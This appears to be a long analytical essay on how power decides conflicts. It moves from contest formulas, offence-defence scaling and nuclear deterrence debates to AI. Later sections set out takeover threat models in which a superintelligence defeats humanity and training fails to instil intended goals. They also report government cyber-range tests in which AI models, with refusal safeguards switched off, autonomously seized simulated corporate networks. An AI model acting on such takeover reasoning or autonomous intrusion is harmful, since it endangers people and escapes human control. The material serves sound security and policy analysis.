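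One reason for this division is that the two forms give different results for a side that makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything to an opponent that makes any effort. Under the difference form with k at 0.5, a side with no strength still has a 0.38 chance of winning against an opponent with a strength of 1, but less than a 0.01 chance against an opponent with a strength of 10. Hirshleifer suggested reading these numbers as shares of the prize as well as chances of winning it. Even if no one resists, a conqueror may not find it worthwhile to track down and seize everything a defeated country owns.

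Rivals can therefore stop fighting under the difference form but not under the ratio form. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. Under the ratio form with m at 1, both spend 25 and each expects half the prize, so each comes out 25 ahead. Both would do better if neither spent anything, but then either could take the whole prize with a tiny effort. Under the difference form with k at 0.04, a small effort brings only a small gain, and the two can keep 50 each without fighting.

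Under the difference form, one side may also give up. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, k is still 0.04, but the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 and takes 93 percent of the prize. The second spends nothing and keeps the other 7 percent, because matching its opponent would mean spending more than it could gain. Under the ratio form, the weaker or less motivated side always spends something.

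The chance of winning also doesn't show how much of its force the winner loses. To calculate this, Hwang uses equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other side. When two equally skilled forces of 2,000 and 1,000 fight to the end, the larger one wins with about 1,730 survivors, a loss of 13 percent. If the fighters are hidden and fire blindly, the rate of losses depends on the size of both forces, and the winner loses 1,000 fighters, or half its force. In both cases, the percentages would be the same for forces of 20,000 and 10,000.

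Lanchester's equations leave out luck, so the larger of two equally skilled forces always wins. Hirshleifer treats them as the ratio form with an infinitely large m. But a narrow victory may not be worth having. If 1,001 fighters met 1,000 and everyone could aim, the larger force would win with about 45 fighters left.

### Thin evidence

Even for wars, Jia and Skaperdas found very few attempts to estimate these formulas from data. Much of the work uses a data set of battles fought since 1600, for which military historians scored each side on qualities such as morale and leadership. The historians knew who had won, which may have affected their scores. For most of the Second World War battles, the data set includes only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, so researchers cannot use those battles to test the difference form.

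The existing results support different forms. According to Jia and Skaperdas, Hwang concluded that the ratio form fits the battles of seventeenth-century Europe. Hirshleifer cited a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War that found additional strength helped most when the two sides were close to equal, as the difference form predicts. Under the ratio form with m at 2, additional strength helps most when a side is 58 percent as strong as its opponent. Jia's comparison, based on professional basketball games, favoured a form closely related to the difference form.

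Numerical strength is also only one of the factors that decide a battle. Jia and Skaperdas report a study by Rotte and Schmidt, who used the same collection of battles to estimate how different advantages changed an attacker's chance of victory. Better leadership raised it by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and surprise by 14. Increasing the attacker's numerical advantage, for example from two to one to three to one, added about 5 points. Superior technology had no clear effect, but that may only be because few of these armies fought opponents with much worse weapons, so the result is weak evidence about a revolutionary technology.

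Applying either formula to AI therefore means borrowing it from fields where the evidence for it is already weak. There is even less support for borrowing the values of m and k, since a value estimated from infantry battles gives no reason to expect the same value in a contest between hacking systems or between companies competing for customers. The formulas are more useful for showing what someone has to believe. A person who thinks a small AI lead will be decisive even after rivals have improved just as fast must believe either that m is large or that something like the difference form applies.

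### What counts as strength

Both formulas also need a figure for each side's strength, and the obvious figures can mislead. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that scholars usually measure power in gross terms, adding up a country's economic output or military spending without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A large, poor country may have an enormous economy but little left over for competing with other states.

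Beckley proposed GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a simple proxy for a country's net resources. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100, but one has 10 people and the other has 100. The first scores 100 × 10, or 1,000, and the second scores 100 × 1, or 100. The measure helps explain why China lost both Opium Wars to Britain in the nineteenth century despite having the larger economy.

Beckley tested the net measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years and found that it predicted their outcomes more accurately than gross measures. He also put it into recent statistical studies from leading journals, and it improved the fit in most of them. By this measure, the United States is further ahead of China than GDP comparisons suggest. Beckley replied to one of the measure's critics, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy, in *Correspondence* (Pomeroy and Beckley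 2019).

The test does not show why the measure works. Rich countries tend to have more to spare, better-educated soldiers and more capable governments, and any of these could help them win. The measure also does not settle which of the two contest formulas to use. If two countries keep the same populations while their economies grow tenfold, both scores rise a hundredfold, so the ratio between them stays the same while the difference grows a hundredfold.

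Still, the distinction between gross and net resources applies to AI. A country's total computing power is a gross figure. If most of its data centres are used to answer customers' questions, and the government cannot easily interrupt that work, the country may have less computing power available for a contest than a rival with a smaller total. The total might matter less than how much of it the government could redirect in an emergency, and how quickly.

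### When rivals combine

Under the ratio form with m at 1, a leader with a strength of 2 has a 0.67 chance of winning against a single rival with a strength of 1. If three such rivals combine, the leader's chance falls to 2/5, or 0.4.

The rivals gain nothing by combining in this case. In a contest with many sides, Tullock's formula gives each side's chance of winning as its strength raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all sides' strengths, each raised to the power m. In a four-way contest with m at 1, the leader's chance is 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.4, the same as when its three rivals combine. The leader is worse off because it faces more opponents, whether or not they cooperate. The rivals gain from combining when m is above 1.

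| Formula | Leader's chance against three united rivals | Leader's chance if all four compete separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ratio form, m = 2 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Ratio form, m = 5 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Difference form, k = 0.5, strengths 2 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Difference form, k = 0.5, strengths 20 and 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the bottom row, where everyone has become ten times stronger, the leader is now almost certain to win if its rivals stay divided, but has practically no chance if they unite. So even if the difference form is right about AI, shared progress helps whichever side is stronger once everyone has chosen a side, and that side may not include the country or company in front.

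The figures for united rivals assume that the three act at the same time, hold nothing back, and combine their strengths without loss. The rivals also have to agree on how to divide what they win, or each will be tempted to let the others do the fighting. The leader may be able to win one of them over with a generous offer. With m at 1, its chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.5 if that rival stays neutral, and to 0.6 if the rival joins its side.

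Some kinds of strength are easier to combine than others. Three countries can pool their soldiers and, with some effort, their computing power, but three copies of a mediocre chess program do not make a brilliant one. If a contest depends on who has the single best AI system, three weaker rivals have to share their research and build a better system together before the contest ends. That requires far more trust than fighting side by side.

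### Attack and defence as both sides invest

Both formulas so far give equally strong sides an even chance, whichever side attacks. Economists sometimes allow for the advantage of defending by multiplying the defender's strength by a constant, but the advantage may change as both sides grow. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines this possibility. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. It is often expressed as the ratio of spending that an attacker needs to win, such as $3 million for every $1 million the defender spends. This ratio assumes that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this need not be true.

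Their first model is of an invasion across a border with 10 points where an attack might come. Each point has room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side, and the attacker needs more than twice as many soldiers as the defender at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defender can put only 100 at each point. The attacker sends its whole army to one point, loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through. With 2,000 soldiers on each side, 1,200 get through. With 4,000 on each side, the number falls back to 800, and with 5,000 no one gets through. Enlarging both armies equally at first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the line, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to leave no gaps.

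Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest the fall of France in 1940 as an illustration. France had built the Maginot Line fortifications along part of its eastern border but had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. German forces took advantage of the gap. If both countries had had twice the resources, the defenders might have done better.

The second model applies the same reasoning to software. An attacker and a defender both search a system for flaws. The defender repairs each flaw it finds, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. If both put in 10 units, the attacker finds 10 flaws. On average, the defender has also found one of these, so the attacker can use the other 9.

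| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker's effort is equal | Usable flaws if the attacker's effort is double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that a lead helps the attacker less as the defender finds more flaws. When the defender's effort is low, an attacker with twice that effort has twice as many usable flaws as an equal attacker. When the defender finds 90 of the 100 flaws, doubling the attacker's effort adds only one usable flaw, and when the defender finds all of them, no lead helps.

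Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that progress in AI will have much the same effect as a large increase in spending by both sides, because copying software and using it to search for flaws both cost little. On this model, better AI tools would help attackers first and defenders later. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender from the start. But the model assumes the supply of flaws is fixed. If programmers, or AI systems that write code, add new flaws faster than defenders can find them, the defender may never reach the bottom row of the table. The model also assumes that attackers cannot use a flaw once the defender has found it, but many organisations take months to install a repair.

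Attackers gain first and defenders later only if a defender can stop attacks at any point it fully covers, and can cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If both sides fire 10, about 2 missiles get through, and if both fire 100, about 20 do. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker, unless the ship can surround itself with a wall of interceptors. Those interceptors would probably get in one another's way. Swarms of small drones might be able to form such a wall, because they can hover and coordinate their movements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

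### Power and the division of benefits

A better chance of winning does not necessarily make war more likely. A weak country that knows it would lose may give in without a fight. Some scholars have therefore argued that peace is most secure when one state is much stronger than the others. Others have argued that it is more secure when power is evenly balanced, because the balance restrains every state's demands. Some statistical studies of past wars have supported the first view, some have supported the second, and some have found no relationship between the balance of power and war.

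Powell (1996) offers an explanation for these mixed results in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. In his model, two states bargain over a territory. Each can propose a new division, accept or reject the other's proposal, or attack. A state is dissatisfied if it expects war to leave it with more than it has now, after subtracting its losses from fighting. If neither state is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten to attack, and there is no risk of war. The risk depends on how far the distribution of power differs from the existing division of territory. An even balance of power is safest only if the territory is already divided evenly.

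This result links the choice of contest formula to the risk of war. Suppose the difference form holds with k at 0.5, and two states have strengths of 2 and 1. They divide a territory worth 100 according to their chances of winning, so the leader holds 62 and the follower 38, and neither has a reason to fight. Then progress makes both ten times stronger. The leader now has a 99 percent chance of winning a war but still holds only 62. If it would lose 10 by fighting, it can expect a net 89 from a war, so it becomes dissatisfied even though both states grew by the same percentage. Under the ratio form, the leader's chance would not have changed, and the old division would still match the distribution of power.

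The follower can avoid war by offering the leader enough to satisfy it, which in this case means giving up another 27. In Powell's model, this would always happen if each side knew the other's costs, so there would never be a war. War becomes possible when the follower is unsure of the leader's costs. Suppose it thinks the leader's cost of fighting is equally likely to be 10 or 30. Offering the leader 89 guarantees peace but leaves the follower with 11. Offering 69 leaves the follower with 31 if the leader's cost is 30, but leads to war if the cost is 10. If a war would cost the follower 5, its expected result from a war is −4, so the lower offer is worth 13.5 on average. The follower therefore does better by making the lower offer and accepting a 50 percent risk of war.

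As in the trade example, the danger disappears if fighting would be damaging enough. Here the leader stays satisfied with its 62 as long as it expects war losses of at least 37, and a rival capable of secure nuclear retaliation could inflict far more. If the progress that strengthens both sides also makes war much more destructive, the leader may become almost certain to win and still have no reason to attack.

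Powell's model has only two states, and it holds the distribution of power fixed while they bargain. It also assumes that the agreement does not make either side stronger. These are serious limits for a contest over AI, where a concession might be chip factories or data centres. Giving these up would weaken the follower, so it might refuse for the same reason that A refused the trade deal. It might do so even if it would have given up something of equal worth but no military value.

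## When a fixed capability is enough whatever rivals have

A threshold capability produces its effect once its owner reaches a fixed level, however strong rivals are. Contest success functions do not describe such capabilities, because they make every result depend on the strength of both sides. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied threshold capability. At the start of the atomic age, Time's *Atomic Age Tomorrow* rejected the idea that the United States would be safe because it could always make more bombs than anyone else. That lead would not matter if 500 bombs were as decisive as 50,000.

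### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons, so its ratio lead over the Soviet Union was infinite. Yet it did not dominate the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

One reason is that America's absolute power was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the early Cold War, puts the American stockpile at 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The new B-36 bomber could reach the Soviet Union across the Arctic from bases in the United States, but the air force had few of them and little experience of flying them. It also lacked escort fighters and detailed information about targets.

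Two atomic bombs destroyed two Japanese cities, and Japan, which was already close to defeat, surrendered within days. Thirteen bombs would not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A weapon far more powerful than was needed to destroy a city was still far from enough to conquer a continental power.

Willingness to attack mattered too. As Pimpale recounts, several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build up its own forces, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was appalled by the likely death toll. The record is not enough to fully separate what the United States could not do from what it would not do. Inability better explains 1946, when it had nine bombs, while restraint explains more of the early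 1950s, when the arsenal was much larger and Soviet forces still had little means of striking back at American cities.

The American monopoly on the bomb was also short. Time reported a forecast by James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, that any nation with the raw materials could build a bomb within five years without American help. The Soviet Union took four years, with the help of spies. Cost was not a great barrier, since the $2 billion the United States had spent was about two weeks of its wartime budget. The American stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, just as the monopoly ended.

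### Striking second

Once both sides had bombs, the damage each could do in a surprise attack became a poor guide to its safety. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that Americans were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. One outdated bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. To deter an attack, a country has to be able to strike back after being hit.

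An example with invented figures shows why this makes retaliation a threshold. Suppose an attacker would abandon any plan that led to 20 warheads hitting its cities. The number that hit is the size of the defender's arsenal, times the share that survives the first strike, times the share of survivors that gets through the attacker's defences.

| Defender's arsenal | Share that survives | Share that gets through | Warheads that arrive |
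|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, at a few known bases | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| 100, well hidden | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| 1,000, well hidden | 50% | 80% | 400 |

The defender can deter the attacker with a hundred hidden weapons but not with a thousand exposed ones. With all thousand hidden, the defender could do ten times as much damage but would be no safer, because 40 warheads were already enough to deter the attacker. The attacker's arsenal matters only if it changes one of the two shares.

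Robert Jervis worked out the political consequences in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The political scientist Nina Tannenwald summarises his theory in *Book Review Roundtable*, which Francis Gavin introduced. Military victory is impossible when neither side can remove the other's ability to retaliate, because the loser can still destroy the winner's society. A state with a secure retaliatory force is therefore safe even if its opponent has a much larger one. Jervis wrote that in these conditions "military advantage loses most of its traditional meaning". If leaders acted on this logic, crises between the superpowers would be rare, and their outcomes would depend little on who had more weapons.

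As Jervis would expect, the superpowers never fought each other directly during the Cold War, but their governments did not behave as if they were safe. Tannenwald notes that they built forces far larger than retaliation required and kept trying to escape vulnerability. In 2002, for example, President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty that had limited missile defences. Jervis argued that leaders kept applying ideas from before the nuclear age, partly because they could not bear to accept vulnerability. They could also persuade themselves that they needed superiority. If American planners thought Soviet leaders took superiority seriously, they had a reason to pursue it even if they saw no military use for it.

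Tannenwald also reports a different explanation from Brendan Green, who thinks the nuclear balance was more delicate than the theory allows. If so, the leaders who pursued superiority may have understood thresholds but doubted that they would stay above theirs. The two explanations have opposite implications for a new technology, because if leaders were merely confused, their forces were secure all along, whereas if Green is right, the security of a retaliatory force has always depended on a continuing contest between hiding forces and finding them.

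### Whether numbers still help

Even if no one can win a nuclear war, one side might still win a crisis, because a crisis can get out of control and the side less willing to run that risk will back down first. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this reasoning when he advised President Kennedy in July 1961, while the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin. He argued that any nuclear strike should aim to convince Soviet leaders that a general war was becoming more likely, and that destroying the target was incidental.

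In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) used this picture of a crisis to argue that arsenal size matters even when both sides can retaliate. A state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one. Suppose A and B each value a disputed prize at 10, and in a war A would lose 90 and B would lose 190. A can hold out until the risk of war reaches 10 percent, where a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 exactly offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 90. B reaches the same point at 5 percent and gives way first. B would accept as much risk as A only if it valued the prize at about 21.

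Kroenig's argument fails if both governments regard their losses as total ruin, because neither would then see its own losses as less severe than the other's. Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, opened an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on a later, longer version of the argument by objecting that it did not overcome the established case against superiority. Kroenig measured damage by warheads launched, cities devastated and people killed, and these totals can keep rising long after a government has stopped caring about the difference. The dispute is therefore partly about whether additional damage stops mattering to governments, and at what point.

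Kroenig tested the theory on 26 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001, using 52 records, one for each side of each crisis. Kroenig found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win, after controlling for conventional military strength, the ability to retaliate and what was at stake.

In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran the analysis and found the result fragile. Each dispute has two records, but they are not independent, because one side's victory is the other's failure, so the 52 records contain only 26 separate pieces of evidence. Kroenig had tried to account for this, but an error in the data grouped the records into 17 clusters instead of 26 and made the estimate look more precise than it was. In the original analysis, the p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if superiority had no effect) was 0.003.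 Correcting the error raised it to 0.039, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 0.072, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

A p-value of 0.072 does not show that superiority is useless. The larger problem is that the result depends heavily on a few cases. Even with the milder adjustment, leaving out the Afghanistan War of 1979 made the result statistically insignificant. Some codings were also doubtful. The data set codes France as a nuclear participant in the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 but records its arsenal as zero, and it ranks India above Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, when no outsider knew which had more usable weapons.

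Outcomes are just as hard to classify. Jervis thought that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to look more like a compromise than an American victory as historians learned more about it. Kroenig counts a compromise as a failure, so accepting that view could change the crisis from a success for the superior side to a failure.

Higgins and colleagues found that winning was more consistently associated with having a secure ability to retaliate. That fits the idea that nuclear strength works as a threshold, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

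The main opposing study, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), examined threats instead of crises. It analysed more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Compellent threats are meant to force an opponent to do something, such as give up territory, whereas deterrent threats are meant to discourage an opponent from acting. The study found that nuclear states were no more likely than non-nuclear states to get their way, even when they had more warheads than their opponent.

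Their explanation is that compellence works best when a state can take what it wants by force or carry out its threat with few bad consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory, and the consequences of using them over a limited dispute would be severe. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book, they add that leaders often passed up chances to exploit their arsenals even when this meant political defeat.

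Kroenig attacked the study in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The data set was new, and almost nothing in the published results predicted success, not even conventional military power or the stakes. The exception was a measure that Sechser and Fuhrmann called resolve, which recorded whether a state had made a show of force. Kroenig also pointed to the study's online appendix, where nuclear-armed challengers did significantly worse in 10 of 29 statistical models. Because it would be strange if weakness helped a state coerce others, he concluded that the coding must be biased. A reader replied that the balance of conventional forces was statistically significant at the standard level in only one of the appendix's 69 models, which is closer to no relationship than to an advantage for the weak.

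Neither study could observe the threats that states decided not to make. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected this selection effect. A weak state that cares little about an issue will concede before a crisis starts. The states that do enter a crisis tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so counting their warheads beforehand will not predict which one wins. The outcome depends on the signals they send during the crisis. Nuclear capability should matter more when a threat surprises its target, because the target had no chance to consider that capability and avoid the confrontation. Downes and Glaser's cases include the American demand for Japan's surrender in 1945.

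This helps explain why the statistics are so unstable. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises follow different logics, so studies that mix them in different proportions will get different answers. If superiority does help, its effect is too small or too uneven to show up reliably in 26 disputes, and none of these studies suggests that it lets a state dictate terms to an opponent that can retaliate. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Ruiz and Preble, 2026) therefore argues that building extra weapons to extract political concessions is a mistake. It holds that deterrence needs a force that will survive an attack, and that anything beyond that adds no security.

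### Superhuman AI as a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take an absolute position on AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at almost every kind of mental work, would defeat humanity in a conflict, though they do not claim to know how. Someone playing chess against the best program can predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make. Similarly, the Aztecs could not have worked out what weapons a Spanish crew carried just by seeing their ship.

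On this view, weaker AIs on the human side do not change the outcome. Much of what an attacker would have to overcome does not improve along with AI. Human bodies remain as vulnerable to disease as before, and power grids take decades to rebuild. An AI that could successfully attack these might need no further advantage over a rival AI that could not protect them. This is a stronger reason to expect a fixed threshold than the analogy with chess, in which a novice using a mediocre program still loses to the best one, because the result of a chess game depends entirely on the gap between the players.

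Defenders could try to build an AI as strong as the attacker. But Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that current training methods do not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended. If they are right, any AI strong enough to protect humanity would be as dangerous as the one it was meant to stop.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from Bostrom's relative test for superpowers and uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. Any superintelligent system would have supercapabilities, but these would be superpowers only if everyone else lacked them. A system that could outwit all of today's human security experts might achieve little if equally capable systems had already spent years strengthening the world's defences.

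Drexler thinks that world is possible because researchers build many AI systems for particular tasks, including building more AI, and can run many copies of any design for many purposes. People could therefore have superintelligent design and security services before anyone built a superintelligent agent pursuing its own goals. A dangerous agent that appeared later would have less AI capacity than the rest of the world combined.

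The defenders would use that time to prepare. AI systems would invent attacks and defences against one another in simulations, with the rules biased towards the attacker and the defence allowed far greater resources. The defenders would deploy the winning defences before they were needed. Surveillance would set an upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do, and security forces would act before a threat exceeded what the defences could handle. Software is a partial exception to the need for constant vigilance, since some operating systems already have mathematically proven security guarantees.

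Much of this depends on who reaches the capability first. Drexler accepts that AI-driven research could open a wide gap between the leader and the runner-up, and that strong capabilities could be decisive if only one side had them. He calls the plan an abstract sketch and leaves open how powerful states would come to accept it. The surveillance alone would be a large demand on governments, which may not agree to it until they have seen the danger.

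A simple model, again with invented figures, shows what each side has to assume about defence. Suppose an attacker needs a strength of 100 to defeat a world with no AI defences, and each unit of defensive strength raises this requirement by c.

| Value of c | Strength needed against an equally strong defender | Strength needed against a defender half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 133 |
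| 1 | No strength is enough | 200 |
| 1.5 | No strength is enough | 400 |
| 2 | No strength is enough | No strength is enough |

When c is 0, defence is useless and the threshold is fixed. But c need not be 0 for a superhuman system to prevail. An attacker that stays twice as strong as the defender will eventually win at any value of c below 2, provided both keep growing. In general, the defence holds permanently only if c is at least as large as the ratio of the attacker's strength to the defender's.

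Drexler's plan would give the defence far more resources than any attacker, which shrinks or reverses the attacker's lead, and run years of simulated attacks, which is meant to raise c. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that the lead will be large or that c will stay low, because the attacker will find methods that no defender has imagined. Drexler proposes exploring such methods beforehand, until designers have a good approximation of every technology that physics allows. This is an enormous task, but if defenders could finish most of it before a hostile system arrived, the Aztec comparison would lose its force, because they would already know most of the methods the attacker could use.

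The value of c probably also differs between kinds of attack. Tests of AI hackers against active defenders help estimate c for attacks on computer networks, but they are little help for a new disease or a campaign of political manipulation. A world could be well defended against most kinds of attack and still lose to the kind for which c is lowest.

### Could AI undo secure retaliation?

A country with a secure nuclear force has some protection even against a rival with much better AI. Pimpale argues that this protection holds only if the country's leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, enough of its weapons survive, and the retaliation causes harm that the attacker cares about. Any technology that gives a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power has to make at least one of these conditions fail.

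In the earlier example, a defender with 100 hidden weapons could expect 40 to arrive, twice the number needed to deter. Suppose AI helps the attacker find hidden weapons and intercept incoming ones, so that only 10 percent survive and 40 percent of those get through. Four would arrive, and deterrence would fail. The defender could get back to the required 20 by expanding its arsenal to 500 weapons or by hiding its existing ones better. The attacker could respond with better sensors and more interceptors. Both sides would then have to watch each other's progress, and a lead that had mattered little while the defender was well above the threshold would matter again.

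*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In it, James Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor a perfect defence against its weapons. An attacker cannot test the whole operation under real conditions, yet must succeed almost completely on the first attempt. Destroying 95 percent of 1,000 weapons would still leave 50. The defender, meanwhile, can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

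If Fearon is right, even a state whose AI had given it an overwhelming economy and the best conventional army could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But his argument applies to states with well-prepared nuclear forces, and a country with a few weapons at known sites is less protected. It also depends on judging what an AI beyond human ability could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the obstacles Fearon lists are the ones people have thought of. His point about testing is harder to dismiss, because even an attacker with a brilliant plan would risk losing its cities if the plan failed the first time.

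Fearon worries more about AGI putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. This danger also arises once a capability threshold is reached. A group that learns to make a biological weapon can cause great harm even if governments have far better AI, unless those governments use their AI to build defences. The threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent against people who have no territory to threaten or do not mind dying.

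Deterrence could fail even if retaliation stays secure. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a disarming strike might attack first, while its own weapons are still effective. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state in this position may feel it has to strike at once. Sarah Kreps, who considers uncertainty about rivals' capabilities the main source of danger, suggests that faster and more open development could reduce it. Brundage thinks speed increases the danger, because hurried competitors neglect safety and security.

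Mueller suggests three ways to prevent such attacks: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival or rewarding its restraint. Threats work badly against sabotage or hacking that the attacker can deny. Reassurance is difficult when the rival fears hidden weapons. To convince a rival that its submarines are still safe, a government might have to reveal how well it can track them, which would help the rival hide them better.

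## Testing AI attackers with and without defenders

Researchers can have an AI attack the same simulated computer network many times and count how often it succeeds, which no one can do with a disarming nuclear strike. The count measures absolute power if nobody responds to the attack, because the target stays the same however well the AI performs, and relative power if a human team or another AI fights back. The best-known results of 2026 come from networks where nobody fought back.

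### Two networks without defenders

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the weakly defended network of a small company. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

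AISI also spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. AISI planted a way in for attackers in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy. The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems.

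AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
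| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title is the length of the fastest run, which cost about $50. The twelve successes in twelve runs could be partly luck, but a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make them refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI says that with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them, as Zorz noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The software also lacked the latest security updates.

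A setup error also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models still had no login details, but in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

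### What the December result establishes

Under these conditions, a model could reliably take over a network that experts had designed to resist attack, at a typical cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The difference is strong evidence that absolute power rose quickly. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

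Tests on real software suggest the same thing. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI describes its own result as a lower bound, because a larger budget or human guidance might improve it.

The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI gives a model that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. This test is absolute because it does not mention what defenders can do with the same model. But whether a target counts as hardened depends on how well people are defending their systems at the time. If every company had used GPT-6.2 Astra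 to strengthen its network, Zero Energy might no longer count as hardened.

A model attacking a network without defenders also has no need to avoid detection. AISI pointed out in April that its ranges did not penalise models for setting off security alerts. On a real network, an alert might lead someone to disconnect the attacker, and a median run of 15.4 hours would give an attentive security team time to notice. A more careful attacker might avoid detection but take longer or fail more often. The December test cannot show whether this would happen, but AISI has said since April that it plans to build ranges with real-time responders.

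The imaginary company also had no chance to use the model first. A real company with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could have attacked its own network for the same $168 a run and repaired whatever the model exploited. Willison (2026) reports that Drew Breunig turned this into a relative rule after the April test. Under this rule, defenders have to spend more on discovering ways in than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The rule assumes that more spending keeps finding new flaws. If the flaws run out, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who has found them all is safe whatever the attacker's budget.

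### Adding a live defender

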